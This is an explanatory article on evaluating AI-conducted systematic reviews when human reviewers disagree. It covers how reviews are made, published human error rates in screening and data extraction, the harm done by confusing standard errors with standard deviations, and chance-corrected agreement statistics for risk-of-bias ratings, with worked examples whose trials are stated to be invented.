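# Judging AI-conducted systematic reviews when expert reviewers disagree

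## How a systematic review is made, and where judgement enters

A systematic review finds, selects, appraises and combines all the research on a stated question, using methods that its authors fix in advance. The original studies it includes, often randomized trials, are called its primary studies. Many reviews end in a meta-analysis, a calculation that merges the results of several primary studies into one figure. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) reports that most clinical guidelines, from blood pressure targets to vaccination schedules, are based on systematic reviews, and that a single review can often take more than a year.

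AI systems can now carry out most of the steps. It is hard to tell whether they do them well, because some decisions in a review have no right answer. Cochrane, an international network of researchers, publishes the standard handbook for reviews of treatments. One of its chapters, *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses* (Deeks, Higgins and colleagues, 2026), describes many of a reviewer's decisions as objective and others as "somewhat arbitrary or unclear". A reviewer who miscopies a number, or breaks a rule in the review's own protocol, has made an error. A judgement item is a decision on which competent reviewers can differ without either having made an error.

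The following example, in which the trials and all their numbers are invented, shows where each arises. A team wants to know whether supervised walking reduces pain in older adults with knee osteoarthritis.

### Question and search

The team starts with a protocol, a written plan that sets out the question and the methods. In it they define the eligible people, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome, for example older adults with knee osteoarthritis, supervised walking, usual care, and pain after three months. They also have to decide the age at which "older" begins. Deeks and colleagues discuss almost the same example and consider 60, 65, 70 and 75 all reasonable lower limits. Suppose the team picks 60. That choice is a judgement, but once it is in the protocol, whether a trial meets it is mostly a question of fact. A protocol is valuable largely because the team makes its judgements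 before anyone knows which choice would favour which result.

Next, a librarian combines terms for the knee condition and for walking into a query and runs it on several databases. Also requiring the word "pain" would shorten the list, but it would miss trials whose abstracts mention only "symptoms". No formula gives the right number of terms, and the HEC Montréal library guide advises balancing too few concepts against too many. A misspelt term, however, is a plain error. The query returns 1,000 records, each with a title and an abstract.

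### Screening

Screening means deciding which records meet the inclusion criteria, first from the abstract and then from the full text. Most of these decisions are easy. A trial in hip patients, for example, is excluded. But Trial C recruited people from the age of 55, and most of its participants were over 60. The protocol has no rule for a trial with this mix of ages. Deeks and colleagues list this situation among the decisions that may call for running the analysis with and without the trial.

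Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 records are eligible, and that a screener, human or machine, keeps 68 records, of which 19 are eligible and 49 are not. The table compares this screener on four common measures with a program that rejects every record.

| Measure | Definition | Screener who keeps 68 | Program that rejects everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (also "recall") | Share of eligible records kept | 19/20 = 95% | 0/20 = 0% |
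| Specificity | Share of ineligible records rejected | 931/980 = 95% | 980/980 = 100% |
| Precision | Share of kept records that are eligible | 19/68 = 28% | Undefined |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that are right | 950/1,000 = 95% | 980/1,000 = 98% |

The useless program scores higher on accuracy because ineligible records outnumber eligible ones by 49 to 1, which gives specificity 98% of the weight in the score and sensitivity only 2%. The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. The team will discard the 49 stray records after some hours spent reading the full texts, but normally nobody looks again at a record that was excluded based on its abstract. Reviewers therefore care most about sensitivity and accept low precision.

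### Data extraction

The 20 eligible records describe 14 trials, since one trial can appear in a conference abstract, a registry entry and several articles. Three of the 14, Trials A, B and C, measured pain at three months. The team now extracts data, which means copying or computing the numbers and facts that the review needs. The number of participants is a matter of fact. A figure that the reviewer has to derive, such as a standard deviation (a measure of spread) calculated from a P value, is usually a matter of fact too.

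Trial B reports three results that could count as "pain". Participants rated their pain over the past week, while walking and at night, each from 0 to 100, and the walking programme lowered these scores by 4, 7 and 1 points compared with usual care. Li, Higgins and Deeks (2024), in *Collecting data*, warn that results can vary a great deal with the choice among such measures. They advise teams to settle the choice in the protocol, for instance by ranking the scales in order of preference or by averaging all the eligible results. If the team has done so, there is one right answer. If the protocol specifies only "pain", one careful extractor may enter −4 and another −7 (a minus sign means less pain), and rereading the article won't show that either is wrong. Entering 4 where the article has −4, however, is an error that anyone with the article can prove.

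### Risk of bias

A trial's results can be reported accurately and still mislead, so reviewers use a structured process to judge how far its methods could have distorted each result. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) explains RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for randomized trials. The tool covers five possible sources of distortion: the randomization, departures from the intended treatment, missing outcome data, the measurement of the outcome, and selective reporting of results. For each source, the reviewer answers "signalling questions" with yes, probably yes, probably no, no, or no information. An algorithm converts the answers into a proposed rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, which the reviewer may override with a written reason.

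Higgins and colleagues describe the questions as reasonably factual, but allow that some require judgement. In Trial B, the participants knew whether they were in the walking group, and they rated their own pain. Those are facts, but the form also requires reviewers to judge whether this knowledge is likely to have influenced the ratings, and the article doesn't include this information. Reviewers must also interpret missing information. If an experienced trials unit runs a large trial for regulatory purposes and the report omits the details of randomization, Higgins and colleagues think "probably yes" may still be a reasonable answer to whether the unit concealed the allocation sequence.

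### Meta-analysis

Suppose the team settles on past-week pain for Trial B. The three trials then give these figures:

| Trial | Difference in pain | Standard error | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −12 | 4 | 1/4² = 0.0625 |
| B | −4 | 2 | 1/2² = 0.25 |
| C | −8 | 4 | 1/4² = 0.0625 |

The standard error expresses how imprecise a trial's result is, and larger trials tend to have smaller ones. In the common method that Deeks and colleagues set out, each trial's weight is 1 divided by the square of its standard error, and the pooled estimate is the weighted average of the trials' results:

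(−12 × 0.0625 − 4 × 0.25 − 8 × 0.0625) / 0.375 = −6.0

The best single estimate is that walking lowers pain by 6 points. Its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the total weight, or 1.63. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from −9.2 to −2.8. This is the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data. Strictly, if we repeated the whole procedure many times, 95% of such intervals would contain the true value.

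Choosing the model is a judgement, even though the arithmetic is a matter of fact. The calculation above is a fixed-effect analysis, which usually assumes that all three trials estimate the same effect. A random-effects analysis allows the true effect to differ between trials, which makes the weights more equal. The next table shows the results under other decisions, with the same standard error for each of Trial B's scales.

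| Decision | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Past-week pain, fixed-effect | −6.0 | −9.2 to −2.8 |
| Pain while walking instead | −8.0 | −11.2 to −4.8 |
| Pain at night instead | −4.0 | −7.2 to −0.8 |
| Trial C left out | −5.6 | −9.1 to −2.1 |
| Random-effects instead | −7.0 | −11.8 to −2.2 |
| Pain at night and random-effects | −6.3 | −13.4 to 0.7 |
| Error: Trial B entered as +4 | −0.7 | −3.9 to 2.5 |

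Deeks and colleagues call such reruns a sensitivity analysis (the term is unrelated to a screener's sensitivity) and strongly encourage them. Taken one at a time, the judgements here change only the size of the benefit. Two of them together extend the interval past zero, so the team could no longer rule out that walking has no effect. The typing error alone removes nearly the whole effect.

### Certainty of the evidence

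Finally, the team rates how far readers can trust the pooled estimate. Most teams use GRADE, which has four levels: high, moderate, low and very low. Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024), in *Completing ‘Summary of findings’ tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*, explain that evidence from randomized trials starts at high. Reviewers then usually lower the rating by one level for each serious problem with risk of bias, inconsistent results, indirect evidence, imprecision, or signs that some studies went unpublished. Schünemann and colleagues call the rating "a result of judgement", though one made within a transparent structure.

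Suppose patients notice a change in pain only if it is at least about 5 points. One reviewer lowers the certainty of the evidence one level, to moderate, because participants rated their own pain. A second reviewer does the same, then lowers it another level, to low, for imprecision, because the interval from −9.2 to −2.8 includes effects too small to notice. In a sample table from Schünemann and colleagues, "probably" accompanies moderate certainty and "may" accompanies low. Depending on the reviewer, a doctor would read that walking probably reduces pain or that it may.

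### Why two people do each step

Cochrane's *Selecting studies to include in the review* requires at least two people to decide independently whether each study is eligible. A second person is desirable but not mandatory for the initial screening of abstracts. Cochrane's *Collecting data from included studies* makes duplicate extraction mandatory for outcome data and "highly desirable" for descriptions of the studies. Other organizations that issue review methods have similar rules. JBI's *Selection of studies*, for example, requires two or more reviewers at both stages of screening. Reviews do not always follow this practice. Büchter, Weise and Pieper (2021), in *Reporting of methods to prepare, pilot and perform data extraction*, examined 152 reviews from 2020 and found that two or more people had extracted data independently in 89% of the Cochrane reviews and 61% of the others.

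Cochrane's reasons for the rule are that a second person catches mistakes and limits the influence of one person's biases. If each of two screeners overlooks 2 of the 20 eligible records, and their lapses are unrelated, the chance that both overlook a given record is 10% of 10%, or 1 in 100, so comparing their lists will expose nearly every miss. The calculation fails where a record is misleading or the criteria are vague, because both people may then make the same mistake.

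When the two answers differ, the reviewers normally discuss them. According to Li and colleagues, the cause is most often an error by one reviewer, which is easily corrected. If they still disagree, a third person decides, and failing that the team can write to the trial's authors. Discussion works well for errors because the reviewers can check the article. On a judgement item, they can agree on an answer without establishing that it is correct. Büchter and colleagues ran into this in their own project. Two of them independently screened 190 titles and abstracts and disagreed on 23, partly because they had different ideas of what counts as a medical intervention. They resolved this by agreeing on a definition, but another pair could have agreed on a different one.

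### What an AI system does

An AI system can take part in every one of these steps. It can draft the search query. For screening, a language model receives the inclusion criteria and an abstract, and returns a decision to keep or reject, often with a reason. Extraction has changed the most. *Data extraction methods for systematic review (semi)automation* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) covered 76 publications on automated extraction, of which 64 dealt with abstracts and only 19 with full texts. A current model can read a whole article and fill in the team's form. It can also answer the signalling questions with supporting quotations, write and run the code for the meta-analysis, and draft the GRADE rating. If the form has one box for pain, the model will enter one number, even if the protocol doesn't specify which pain result to use.

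Work is AI-assisted when a person checks each of the system's outputs, and fully automated when nobody checks them. These labels describe single steps better than whole reviews, because a team might leave abstract screening to the system but still check every number it extracts. Such checking differs from duplicate review because the checker sees the system's answer first. Li and colleagues cite a comparison among human reviewers in which two people extracting data independently made fewer errors than one person extracting and a second verifying.

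To test a system, researchers usually compare its answers with those of a finished human review. The review gives one number for Trial B and rarely describes the discussion behind it. Of the 145 reviews in Büchter and colleagues' sample that included any studies, five reported disagreements during extraction. Suppose the two human extractors recorded −4 and −7, then settled on −4. If a system returns −7, the comparison counts it as a mistake, just as it would if the system had invented the number. The same answer would have counted as correct if the extractor who recorded −7 had persuaded the other.

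## Errors that can be checked against the source

Someone has to go back to the article to tell whether a −7 was invented or is defensible. The same test works at every step of a review. A decision or an entry is an error when rechecking the trial's publications, its registry record or the review's protocol is enough to prove it wrong.

Human reviewers make many such errors. Anyone judging an AI system needs to know how many, both to compare it with human reviewers and because the human reviews used to score it contain these errors too.

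### Published error rates for extraction

*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* (Mathes, Klaßen and Pieper, 2017) found only six studies that had measured extraction errors. The table gives the rates from four of them.

| What the researchers checked | What they counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews from one Cochrane group | Reviews with at least one data error | 50% |
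| 27 meta-analyses, two trials from each | Meta-analyses with at least one trial result off by more than 0.1 standard deviations | 63% |
| Two reviews of hip replacement, against a third | Trial results that differed from the third review | 8% to 42% |
| Extractors with little, moderate or much experience | Wrong or missing items | 24% to 26% |

The first two rates are high partly because the unit counted is large. A review may contain hundreds of numbers, and one wrong number is enough to put it among the 50%. The third row comes from *A case study of binary outcome data extraction across three systematic reviews* (2013), in which Carroll and colleagues used their own review as the reference standard, the set of answers treated as correct. The 42% at the top of their range is for differences in selection, where another team took a different result from the same article. For inaccurate numbers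 alone, the range was 8% to 17%. Some of the differences in selection may be judgement items, and the other team may have been right.

### Errors in 829 meta-analyses of side effects

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Validity of data extraction in evidence synthesis practice of adverse events*, checked a much larger sample of 201 reviews of side effects and other harms. These reviews contained 829 meta-analyses and 10,386 trial entries, each giving the number of participants and the number of events in each of two groups. Four members of the team looked for these numbers in the trials' articles and supplements, on ClinicalTrials.gov and on company websites. They counted an error when the numbers did not match, unless the reviewers had reported getting the data from the trial's authors.

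Xu and colleagues counted 1,762 errors, which they sorted into five types. The errors occurred in 17.0% of the trial entries and affected 66.8% of the meta-analyses and 85.1% of the reviews.

| Type | Number | What happened | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical | 867 (49.2%) | A typing slip, a miscalculation, or a number from another outcome | 482 cases of heart failure entered, where the trial had 68; the 482 were patients who stopped treatment because of toxicity |
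| Ambiguous | 526 (29.9%) | The outcome is loosely defined, and no source contains the number | 9 and 17 cases of heart failure entered, where the trial gives only a total of 14 cardiac events |
| Zero assumption | 221 (12.5%) | The trial doesn't report the outcome, and the reviewers entered zero | No severe infections entered for a trial that has no such outcome |
| Misidentification | 115 (6.5%) | An eligible trial left out, an ineligible one included, or one trial counted twice | Two articles about the same trial entered as two trials |
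| Mismatching | 33 (1.9%) | The right numbers in the wrong groups | Groups of 55 and 53 people entered as 53 and 55 |

Xu and colleagues define an ambiguous error as one where nobody can tell from the sources whether the number is right, and they regard the zero assumption as a special case of the same problem. Excluding these two types leaves 1,015 errors and lowers the share of wrong trial entries from 17.0% to 9.8%. The checkers also rechecked their own extraction and found error rates between 0.5% and 5.4%, depending on the person.

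Xu and colleagues corrected the data and reran the 288 meta-analyses that had errors but none of the ambiguous type, to see how much the errors mattered. The estimate changed by at least 20% in 37 of them (12.8%) and by at least 50% in 13 (4.5%). The direction of the effect reversed in 10 (3.5%), and in eight of those a treatment that had looked harmful now looked beneficial. The result gained or lost statistical significance in 19 (6.6%), roughly meaning that the confidence interval began or stopped excluding "no effect". These percentages leave out the 275 meta-analyses with no errors. If we include them, correction reversed the direction in 1.8% of the meta-analyses and changed the significance in 3.4%.

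Harms are often rare, so a small extraction error can change the result. Xu and colleagues give the example of a trial with 50 people in each group, two deaths in the treatment group and one in the control group. The treatment appears to double the risk of death, but if an extractor enters one death instead of two, the difference disappears. Errors may matter less for other outcomes. In the Cochrane reviews from the first table, every data error changed a summary result, but according to Mathes and colleagues none changed a review's conclusions.

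### Errors in screening

Screening errors are harder to define, because the right answer often depends on a full text that the screener hasn't seen. Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, examined 25 reviews from one American centre, in which two people had independently screened 139,467 records. If either person kept a record, the team read its full text. Wang and colleagues counted an error whenever a screener's decision on an abstract differed from the final list of included studies. The error rate was 10.76% overall, ranging from 5.76% to 21.11% depending on the clinical area and type of question.

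Most of these errors were false inclusions, which are less serious than false exclusions. The reviews finally included 5.48% of the records. Each of those records can have had at most one false exclusion, because a record that both people rejected could not reach the final list. With two decisions per record, false exclusions make up at most 2.74% of all decisions. The remaining errors, at least 8% of decisions and about three-quarters of all errors, must be false inclusions. Many of those were probably correct decisions at the time, because an abstract often lacks the detail that would rule a study out, and a careful screener then keeps it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that such errors may be nobody's fault. Their method cannot detect the most serious mistake, in which both people wrongly reject the same record.

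A randomized trial on Cochrane's crowdsourcing platform measured missed studies more directly. Its 280 participants made 24,942 decisions on 2,000 abstracts from two published reviews, which were scored against the reviews' own decisions. Sensitivity was 86.6% (95% confidence interval 80.6% to 91.2%) for a single screener and 97.5% (95.1% to 98.8%) for a pair. Specificity was lower for a pair, at 68.7% rather than 79.2%, because a pair keeps whatever either member keeps. In the invented search on walking, with 20 eligible records among 1,000, a single screener would miss nearly three of the 20. A pair would miss about one eligible record in every two reviews of that size, but would read roughly 100 more irrelevant full texts per review. The pair's miss rate of 2.5% is close to the 1.8% (13.4% of 13.4%) expected if the two screeners' lapses were unrelated, so most of the misses in this trial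 were probably individual lapses.

Waffenschmidt and colleagues (2019) reviewed four evaluations covering 23 single screenings and found that one person screening alone missed a median of 5% of the studies. Experienced reviewers missed a median of 3% and less experienced reviewers 13%, and the worst screening missed 58%. The effect of these misses on a review's conclusions is less clear. *Increasing the efficiency of study selection for systematic reviews using prioritization tools* cites one evaluation in which single screening left the conclusions unchanged, and another in which it changed them substantially in three of six screenings.

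### What a second extractor removes

Trials of single against double extraction reached different results because they used different comparisons. Two found little benefit from double extraction, while another found that a second person removed about a third of the errors.

*Comparison of single versus double data extraction*, by Buscemi, Vandermeer and colleagues, used 30 trials of melatonin for sleep disorders to compare two methods, each involving two people. In double extraction, both people extracted the data independently. In what the team called single extraction, one person extracted the data and the other verified it. *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) cites the error rates as 14.5% for double extraction and 17.7% for single, a gap of 3.2 percentage points, or about 22% of the lower rate. Mathes and colleagues give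 this relative difference as 21.7% and label it correctly in their table, but their text calls it a "risk difference", which would make the gap almost seven times as large. A second look is enough to settle this error, yet it appears in a review of such errors, whose data a second person had verified.

Saldanha, Smith and colleagues, in *Data Abstraction Assistant, a new tool, saves time without compromising the accuracy*, describe a trial with 26 pairs of extractors and 48 articles that also compared independent extraction with verification. Independent extraction took about 142 minutes per article and verification about 90. Zhu and colleagues cite final error rates of 15% for independent extraction and 16% for verification. Both trials therefore suggest that verification is nearly as accurate as independent extraction, but neither measured how accurately one person extracts data without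 help.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reported the third trial in the published version of *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*. They asked 100 postgraduate students to extract side-effect data from 10 drug trials and 10 trials of other treatments. The students first worked alone, and then 43 pairs compared their entries and discussed the differences.

| Share with an error | Alone | After cross-checking |
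|---|---|---|
| Drug trials | 64.7% | 44.9% |
| Other trials | 59.9% | 39.5% |
| Single numbers, drug trials | 36.3% | 24.1% |
| Single numbers, other trials | 34.1% | 20.8% |

Cross-checking removed between 31% and 39% of the errors, depending on the row. It did not reduce the share of numbers in the wrong group, which rose from 10.2% to 12.7%, though the rise may be due to chance. In the preprint of the same trial, Zhu and colleagues suspect that the students checked whether a number was right but overlooked which group it belonged to.

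The absolute error rates are probably higher than those of professional teams. The students were reading in a second language, and those with experience of meta-analysis made errors in 53% of trials, compared with 68% for the others. The evidence for cross-checking is also weaker than a fully randomized study would provide, because the study randomized only which set of trials each student extracted first and estimated the effect of the second person with a before-and-after comparison.

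Published reviews show no clear benefit from duplicate extraction or checking. Of the 201 reviews that Xu and colleagues checked, 83% reported two extractors, and those that reported duplicate extraction or checking were about as likely to contain errors as the rest. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a benefit, and some reviews may have reported two extractors without both people doing the work carefully.

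### A standard error entered as a standard deviation

Some extraction errors do far more damage than others. *Common statistical errors in systematic reviews* (Kanellopoulou, Dwan and Richardson, 2025) lists confusing the standard deviation (SD) with the standard error (SE) among the most common data entry mistakes. The SE of a group's average is the SD of its members' values divided by the square root of the number of members.

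Take an invented trial with 100 people in each group and an SD of 10. The SE of each average is 10/√100 = 1. As in the walking example, the trial's fixed-effect weight is 1 divided by the variance (the squared SE) of the difference between the groups:

Correct entry: variance = 10²/100 + 10²/100 = 2, so weight = 1/2 = 0.5

SE entered as SD: variance = 1²/100 + 1²/100 = 0.02, so weight = 1/0.02 = 50

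The trial gets 100 times its proper weight. When the groups are the same size, the factor is the number of people per group, so the error is worst in large trials, which already have the most influence.

Now suppose five trials have this size and SD. In four of them the treatment lowered pain by 2 points, and in the fifth by 8. The next table shows the pooled estimate with and without the mistake in the fifth trial. The random-effects rows use the DerSimonian–Laird method, a common way to estimate how much the true effect varies between trials.

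| Analysis | Pooled estimate | 95% confidence interval | Fifth trial's share of weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-effect, correct | −3.2 | −4.4 to −2.0 | 20% |
| Fixed-effect, SE entered as SD | −7.8 | −8.0 to −7.5 | 96% |
| Random-effects, correct | −3.2 | −5.6 to −0.8 | 20% |
| Random-effects, SE entered as SD | −3.3 | −7.1 to 0.4 | 22% |

In the fixed-effect analysis, the fifth trial almost entirely determines the pooled estimate, and the interval becomes falsely narrow. In the random-effects analysis, the estimate changes little, but the interval now includes zero. A rounding error matters much less. If the fifth trial's result is −7.96 and the extractor cuts it to −7.9 instead of rounding it to −8.0, the pooled estimate in the fixed-effect analysis moves by 0.02 points, which is too little for a patient or doctor to notice.

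When trials use different scales, mistaking a standard error for a standard deviation (SD) inflates the effect itself. Reviewers divide each difference by its SD to make the results comparable, and the standard error is smaller than the SD. In *With Great Power Comes Great Responsibility*, Kadlec, Sainani and Nimphius (2022) describe a meta-analysis that reported a 25 kg gain in the squat as an improvement of 14.1 SDs instead of 3.1. They found the same mistake in 9 of 20 highly cited meta-analyses on strength training, and another 5 did not report enough detail to check.

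Sandercock (2024), in *The Standard Error/Standard Deviation Mix-Up*, reanalysed a much-cited meta-analysis of recreational football and aerobic fitness. Nine of its 16 effect sizes had been calculated by treating standard errors as standard deviations, and correcting them cut the pooled effect from 1.46 to 0.54 standard deviations. An effect of 14 standard deviations should make any reader suspicious, but most such errors are harder to spot, and only three of the nine here stood out as implausibly large. All nine articles had clearly labelled the figure as a standard error, so checking them again would have exposed every mistake.

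### Severity classes and comparable rates

If every error counts equally, a person who makes ten rounding slips looks worse than one who makes a single SE mix-up, though the second has done more harm. Error counts therefore need severity classes. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a planned comparison, has three. An inconsequential error, such as a difference in how much detail someone records about the inclusion criteria, most likely leaves the interpretation unchanged. A minor error, such as a small rounding mistake, may affect the interpretation. A major error, such as a fabricated number, would lead to inaccurate conclusions if uncorrected.

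The type of error alone isn't enough to assign these classes. Entering groups of 55 and 53 people as 53 and 55 hardly matters, but swapping the numbers of events can. In one case from *Systematic Reviews and Meta-Analyses of Home Telemonitoring Interventions for Patients*, reviewers had reversed the hospital admissions in a single trial. This made telemonitoring appear to cut the risk of admission by 27% instead of the correct 22%, and made the trials look more consistent than they were. The wording "may or may not affect" also relies heavily on the judgment of the person classifying the error. For numbers that enter a meta-analysis, it is better to rerun the calculation and see how much the result changes, as Xu and colleagues did with their thresholds of 20% and 50%. Descriptive items, such as a trial's setting, have no calculation to rerun, so they still need verbal classes.

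Severity classes don't make two studies comparable unless both define "error" the same way. How they treat missing items can be enough to decide the result. In *Does level of experience matter when abstracting data for systematic reviews?*, E, Saldanha and colleagues looked at individual extractors in the trial with 26 pairs. For items about outcomes and results, they put omissions at 45% and incorrect entries at 5%. The same extractors would look far more accurate in a study that counted only incorrect entries. Linked items raise a similar problem. An extractor who picks the wrong primary outcome will also record the wrong time point and the wrong result for it, and a study could count that as one error or three. Under the 2026 protocol, this counts as one error, and 26 of the 70 items depend on another item in this way.

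Papers can report different error rates even for the same study. Mathes and colleagues report errors in half of the Cochrane reviews in the oldest study they include, while Xu and colleagues cite that study as finding errors in 20 of 34 reviews, or 59%. If an AI system got 12% of items wrong, it would seem more accurate than the students who got more than a third of their numbers wrong, but less accurate than published reviews, in which 9.8% of trial entries were provably wrong. Neither comparison would mean much unless someone had scored the system and the people on the same items, using the same definition of an error.

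## Judgements on which trained reviewers disagree

Two reviewers can read Trial B's article correctly and still disagree about whether participants rated their pain differently because they knew they were in the walking group. Rereading the article won't settle this, so researchers can only measure how often reviewers agree on such an item, not calculate an error rate.

### Two ways to correct for chance

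The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two reviewers give the same answer, but it can overstate how well they agree. Suppose two screeners each keep 20 of 1,000 records, and only 10 records are on both lists. They agree on those 10 and on the 970 that both reject, so their observed agreement is 98%, but they disagree on 20 of the 30 records that at least one of them kept.

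Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. To find the expected agreement, imagine that each screener still keeps 20 records but picks them at random. The chance that both keep a given record is 0.02 × 0.02, and the chance that both reject it is 0.98 × 0.98:

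expected = 0.0004 + 0.9604 = 0.9608

kappa = (0.98 − 0.9608) / (1 − 0.9608) = 0.49

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, argues that this method misjudges chance agreement when one answer is very rare or very common. On Gwet's account, agreement is due to chance only when at least one rater is guessing. People who guess would keep about half the records, so two screeners who keep 2% are probably guessing very little. Gwet estimates the probability of a guess as 4p(1 − p), where p is the average share of records kept. This equals 1 when the screeners keep half the records, and approaches 0 when they keep almost none or almost all. Half of the guesses will produce agreement by luck, which gives a chance term of 2p(1 − p). Gwet's coefficient, AC1, puts this term into the same formula:

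expected = 2 × 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0392

AC1 = (0.98 − 0.0392) / (1 − 0.0392) = 0.98

The next table adds two more invented pairs of screeners, again with 1,000 records.

| Records each screener keeps | Records on both lists | Observed agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 | 0.96 |
| 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The pair in the second row chose none of the same records and still get an AC1 of 0.96. Kappa is more useful than AC1 for screening, where the few eligible records matter most, but it can be misleading in other settings. Gwet gives an example in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94%), yet a statistic closely related to kappa is −0.03 because nearly everyone is in the same category.

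The same judgements by the same two reviewers can produce an AC1 of 0.98 and a kappa of 0.49. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the two coefficients cannot be compared, and that the usual verbal labels for kappa do not fit AC1. Those labels, from Landis and Koch, include "moderate" for 0.41 to 0.60 and "substantial" for 0.61 to 0.80. According to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*, Landis and Koch acknowledged that the cut-offs are arbitrary.

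Fleiss' kappa handles more than two raters. Weighted kappa and its counterpart AC2 give partial credit for ratings that are close on an ordered scale, for example when one reviewer answers "low" and another "unclear". If a paper reports 0.9 for an AI system and 0.5 for human reviewers, a reader first needs to know whether both numbers are the same coefficient.

### The same trials rated by different teams

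Most of the evidence on risk of bias concerns Cochrane's first tool, which came before RoB 2. Reviewers using the first tool rate up to seven features of a trial as low, unclear or high risk.

Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014), in *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, had a new panel rate 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews. Two panel members rated each trial independently, without seeing the Cochrane ratings, and then agreed on a joint rating. The table shows weighted kappas for agreement between the panel's joint ratings and the Cochrane authors' ratings, and for agreement between individual panel members.

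| Item | What it covers | Panel vs Cochrane authors | Within the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | How the trial produced its random order | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Allocation concealment | Whether staff could foresee the next assignment | 0.30 | 0.79 |
| Blinding of participants and staff | Whether they knew who got which treatment | 0.15 | 0.56 |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | Whether those measuring the outcome knew | 0.41 | 0.54 |
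| Incomplete data | Whether missing results could mislead | 0.24 | 0.71 |
| Selective reporting | Whether the trial left out some outcomes | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| Overall rating | | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The overall kappa of 0.02 means that the two groups agreed about as often as chance would predict. The Cochrane authors rated 66 trials as high risk, and the panel rated 31 as high risk. The panel rated 45 of the Cochrane authors' 66 high-risk trials as unclear. Part of the gap arises because a single high-risk item makes the whole trial high risk, so a disagreement on one item can change the overall rating.

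The panel also had its own written rules. For example, it accepted envelopes as adequate concealment only if the article described them as sequentially numbered, opaque and sealed, and it rated incomplete data as high risk if more than 20% of participants had dropped out. The Cochrane teams had not agreed to these rules, and 12 of the 17 reviews did not clearly specify which outcome their ratings referred to. The kappa of 0.02 therefore reflects differences in conventions as well as differences between reviewers.

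Bertizzolo, Bossuyt and colleagues (2019), in *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomised controlled trials*, used a much larger sample and looked for reasons for the disagreements. They found 1,604 trials that more than one Cochrane review had assessed, and compared two reviews' ratings of each trial. Agreement, uncorrected for chance, ranged from 57% for incomplete data to 81% for sequence generation. Of the disagreements on sequence generation, 3% were between low and high risk, compared with a third of those on incomplete data.

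Bertizzolo and colleagues then examined half the trials in detail, opening the trial reports where necessary. Depending on the item, 65% to 90% of the disagreements arose because reviewers interpreted the same information differently. Another 24% of disagreements on sequence generation and 19% on allocation concealment arose because one team had extra information, usually from writing to the trial's authors. Reviewers overlooked a clear statement in the report in only 1% to 6% of cases, and entered a rating that contradicted their own stated reason in another 1% to 6%.

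The following examples come from their paper. In each row, two Cochrane reviews were assessing the same trial.

| What the reviewers knew | One review | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed, numbered envelopes, with no mention of whether they were opaque | Low | Unclear |
| Participants could not be blinded to this treatment | Low | High |
| "Double blind", with no further details | Low | Unclear |
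| 27% of participants dropped out, with reasons given | Low | High |

The second row resembles the walking trial. One team seems to have excused the lack of blinding because it was unavoidable, while the other considered only whether it could distort the result. Such cases accounted for 36% of the differences in interpretation on blinding of participants and staff.

Some differences in interpretation, however, are errors rather than judgement items. Bertizzolo and colleagues found 149 differences in interpretation for allocation concealment, and in 40 of them at least one team had misunderstood the item or confused it with another, for instance by citing whether participants knew their treatment. Anyone with Cochrane's handbook can show that this is an error. Barcot, Boric and colleagues (2019), in *Risk of bias judgments for random sequence generation in Cochrane systematic reviews*, likewise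 found that ratings frequently departed from the handbook. Such mistakes continue with the newer tool, RoB 2. It requires a rating for each outcome, but Minozzi, Gonzalez-Lorenzo and colleagues (2022), in *Adherence of systematic reviews to Cochrane RoB2 guidance was frequently poor*, found that many reviews gave one rating to the whole study.

In a smaller study, *Disagreements in risk of bias assessment for randomized controlled trials*, Yao, Shen and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion about why reviewers disagree. They compared ratings of 78 hypertension trials across 26 Cochrane reviews and found only 24% agreement for sequence generation but 95% for blinding of outcome assessors. The most common reason for disagreement was that reviewers had extracted different information from the same trial. However, Yao and colleagues classified disagreements by the reasons stated in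 the reviews. When two reviews cite different passages, those reasons often don't show whether one team missed a passage or read it and thought it unimportant. The estimate from Bertizzolo and colleagues is more convincing on this point because they also consulted the trial reports.

### Experienced raters using RoB 2

Cochrane revised the tool partly because of these problems. *RoB 2*, the paper that introduced the revision, mentions confusion over whether unblinded trials are automatically at high risk of bias, and earlier studies that found "only moderate reliability". The signalling questions were meant to leave less room for personal interpretation.

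Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues (2020), in *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)*, had four raters independently apply the new tool to one outcome from each of 70 trials. Agreement on the overall rating, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). Agreement was highest for the randomization process (0.45) and lowest for departures from the intended treatment in trials where the question was the effect of being assigned to a treatment (0.04). The raters had substantial experience of systematic reviews and spent an average of 28 minutes on each outcome. They reported trouble with the new terminology and with trials on subjects they didn't know well.

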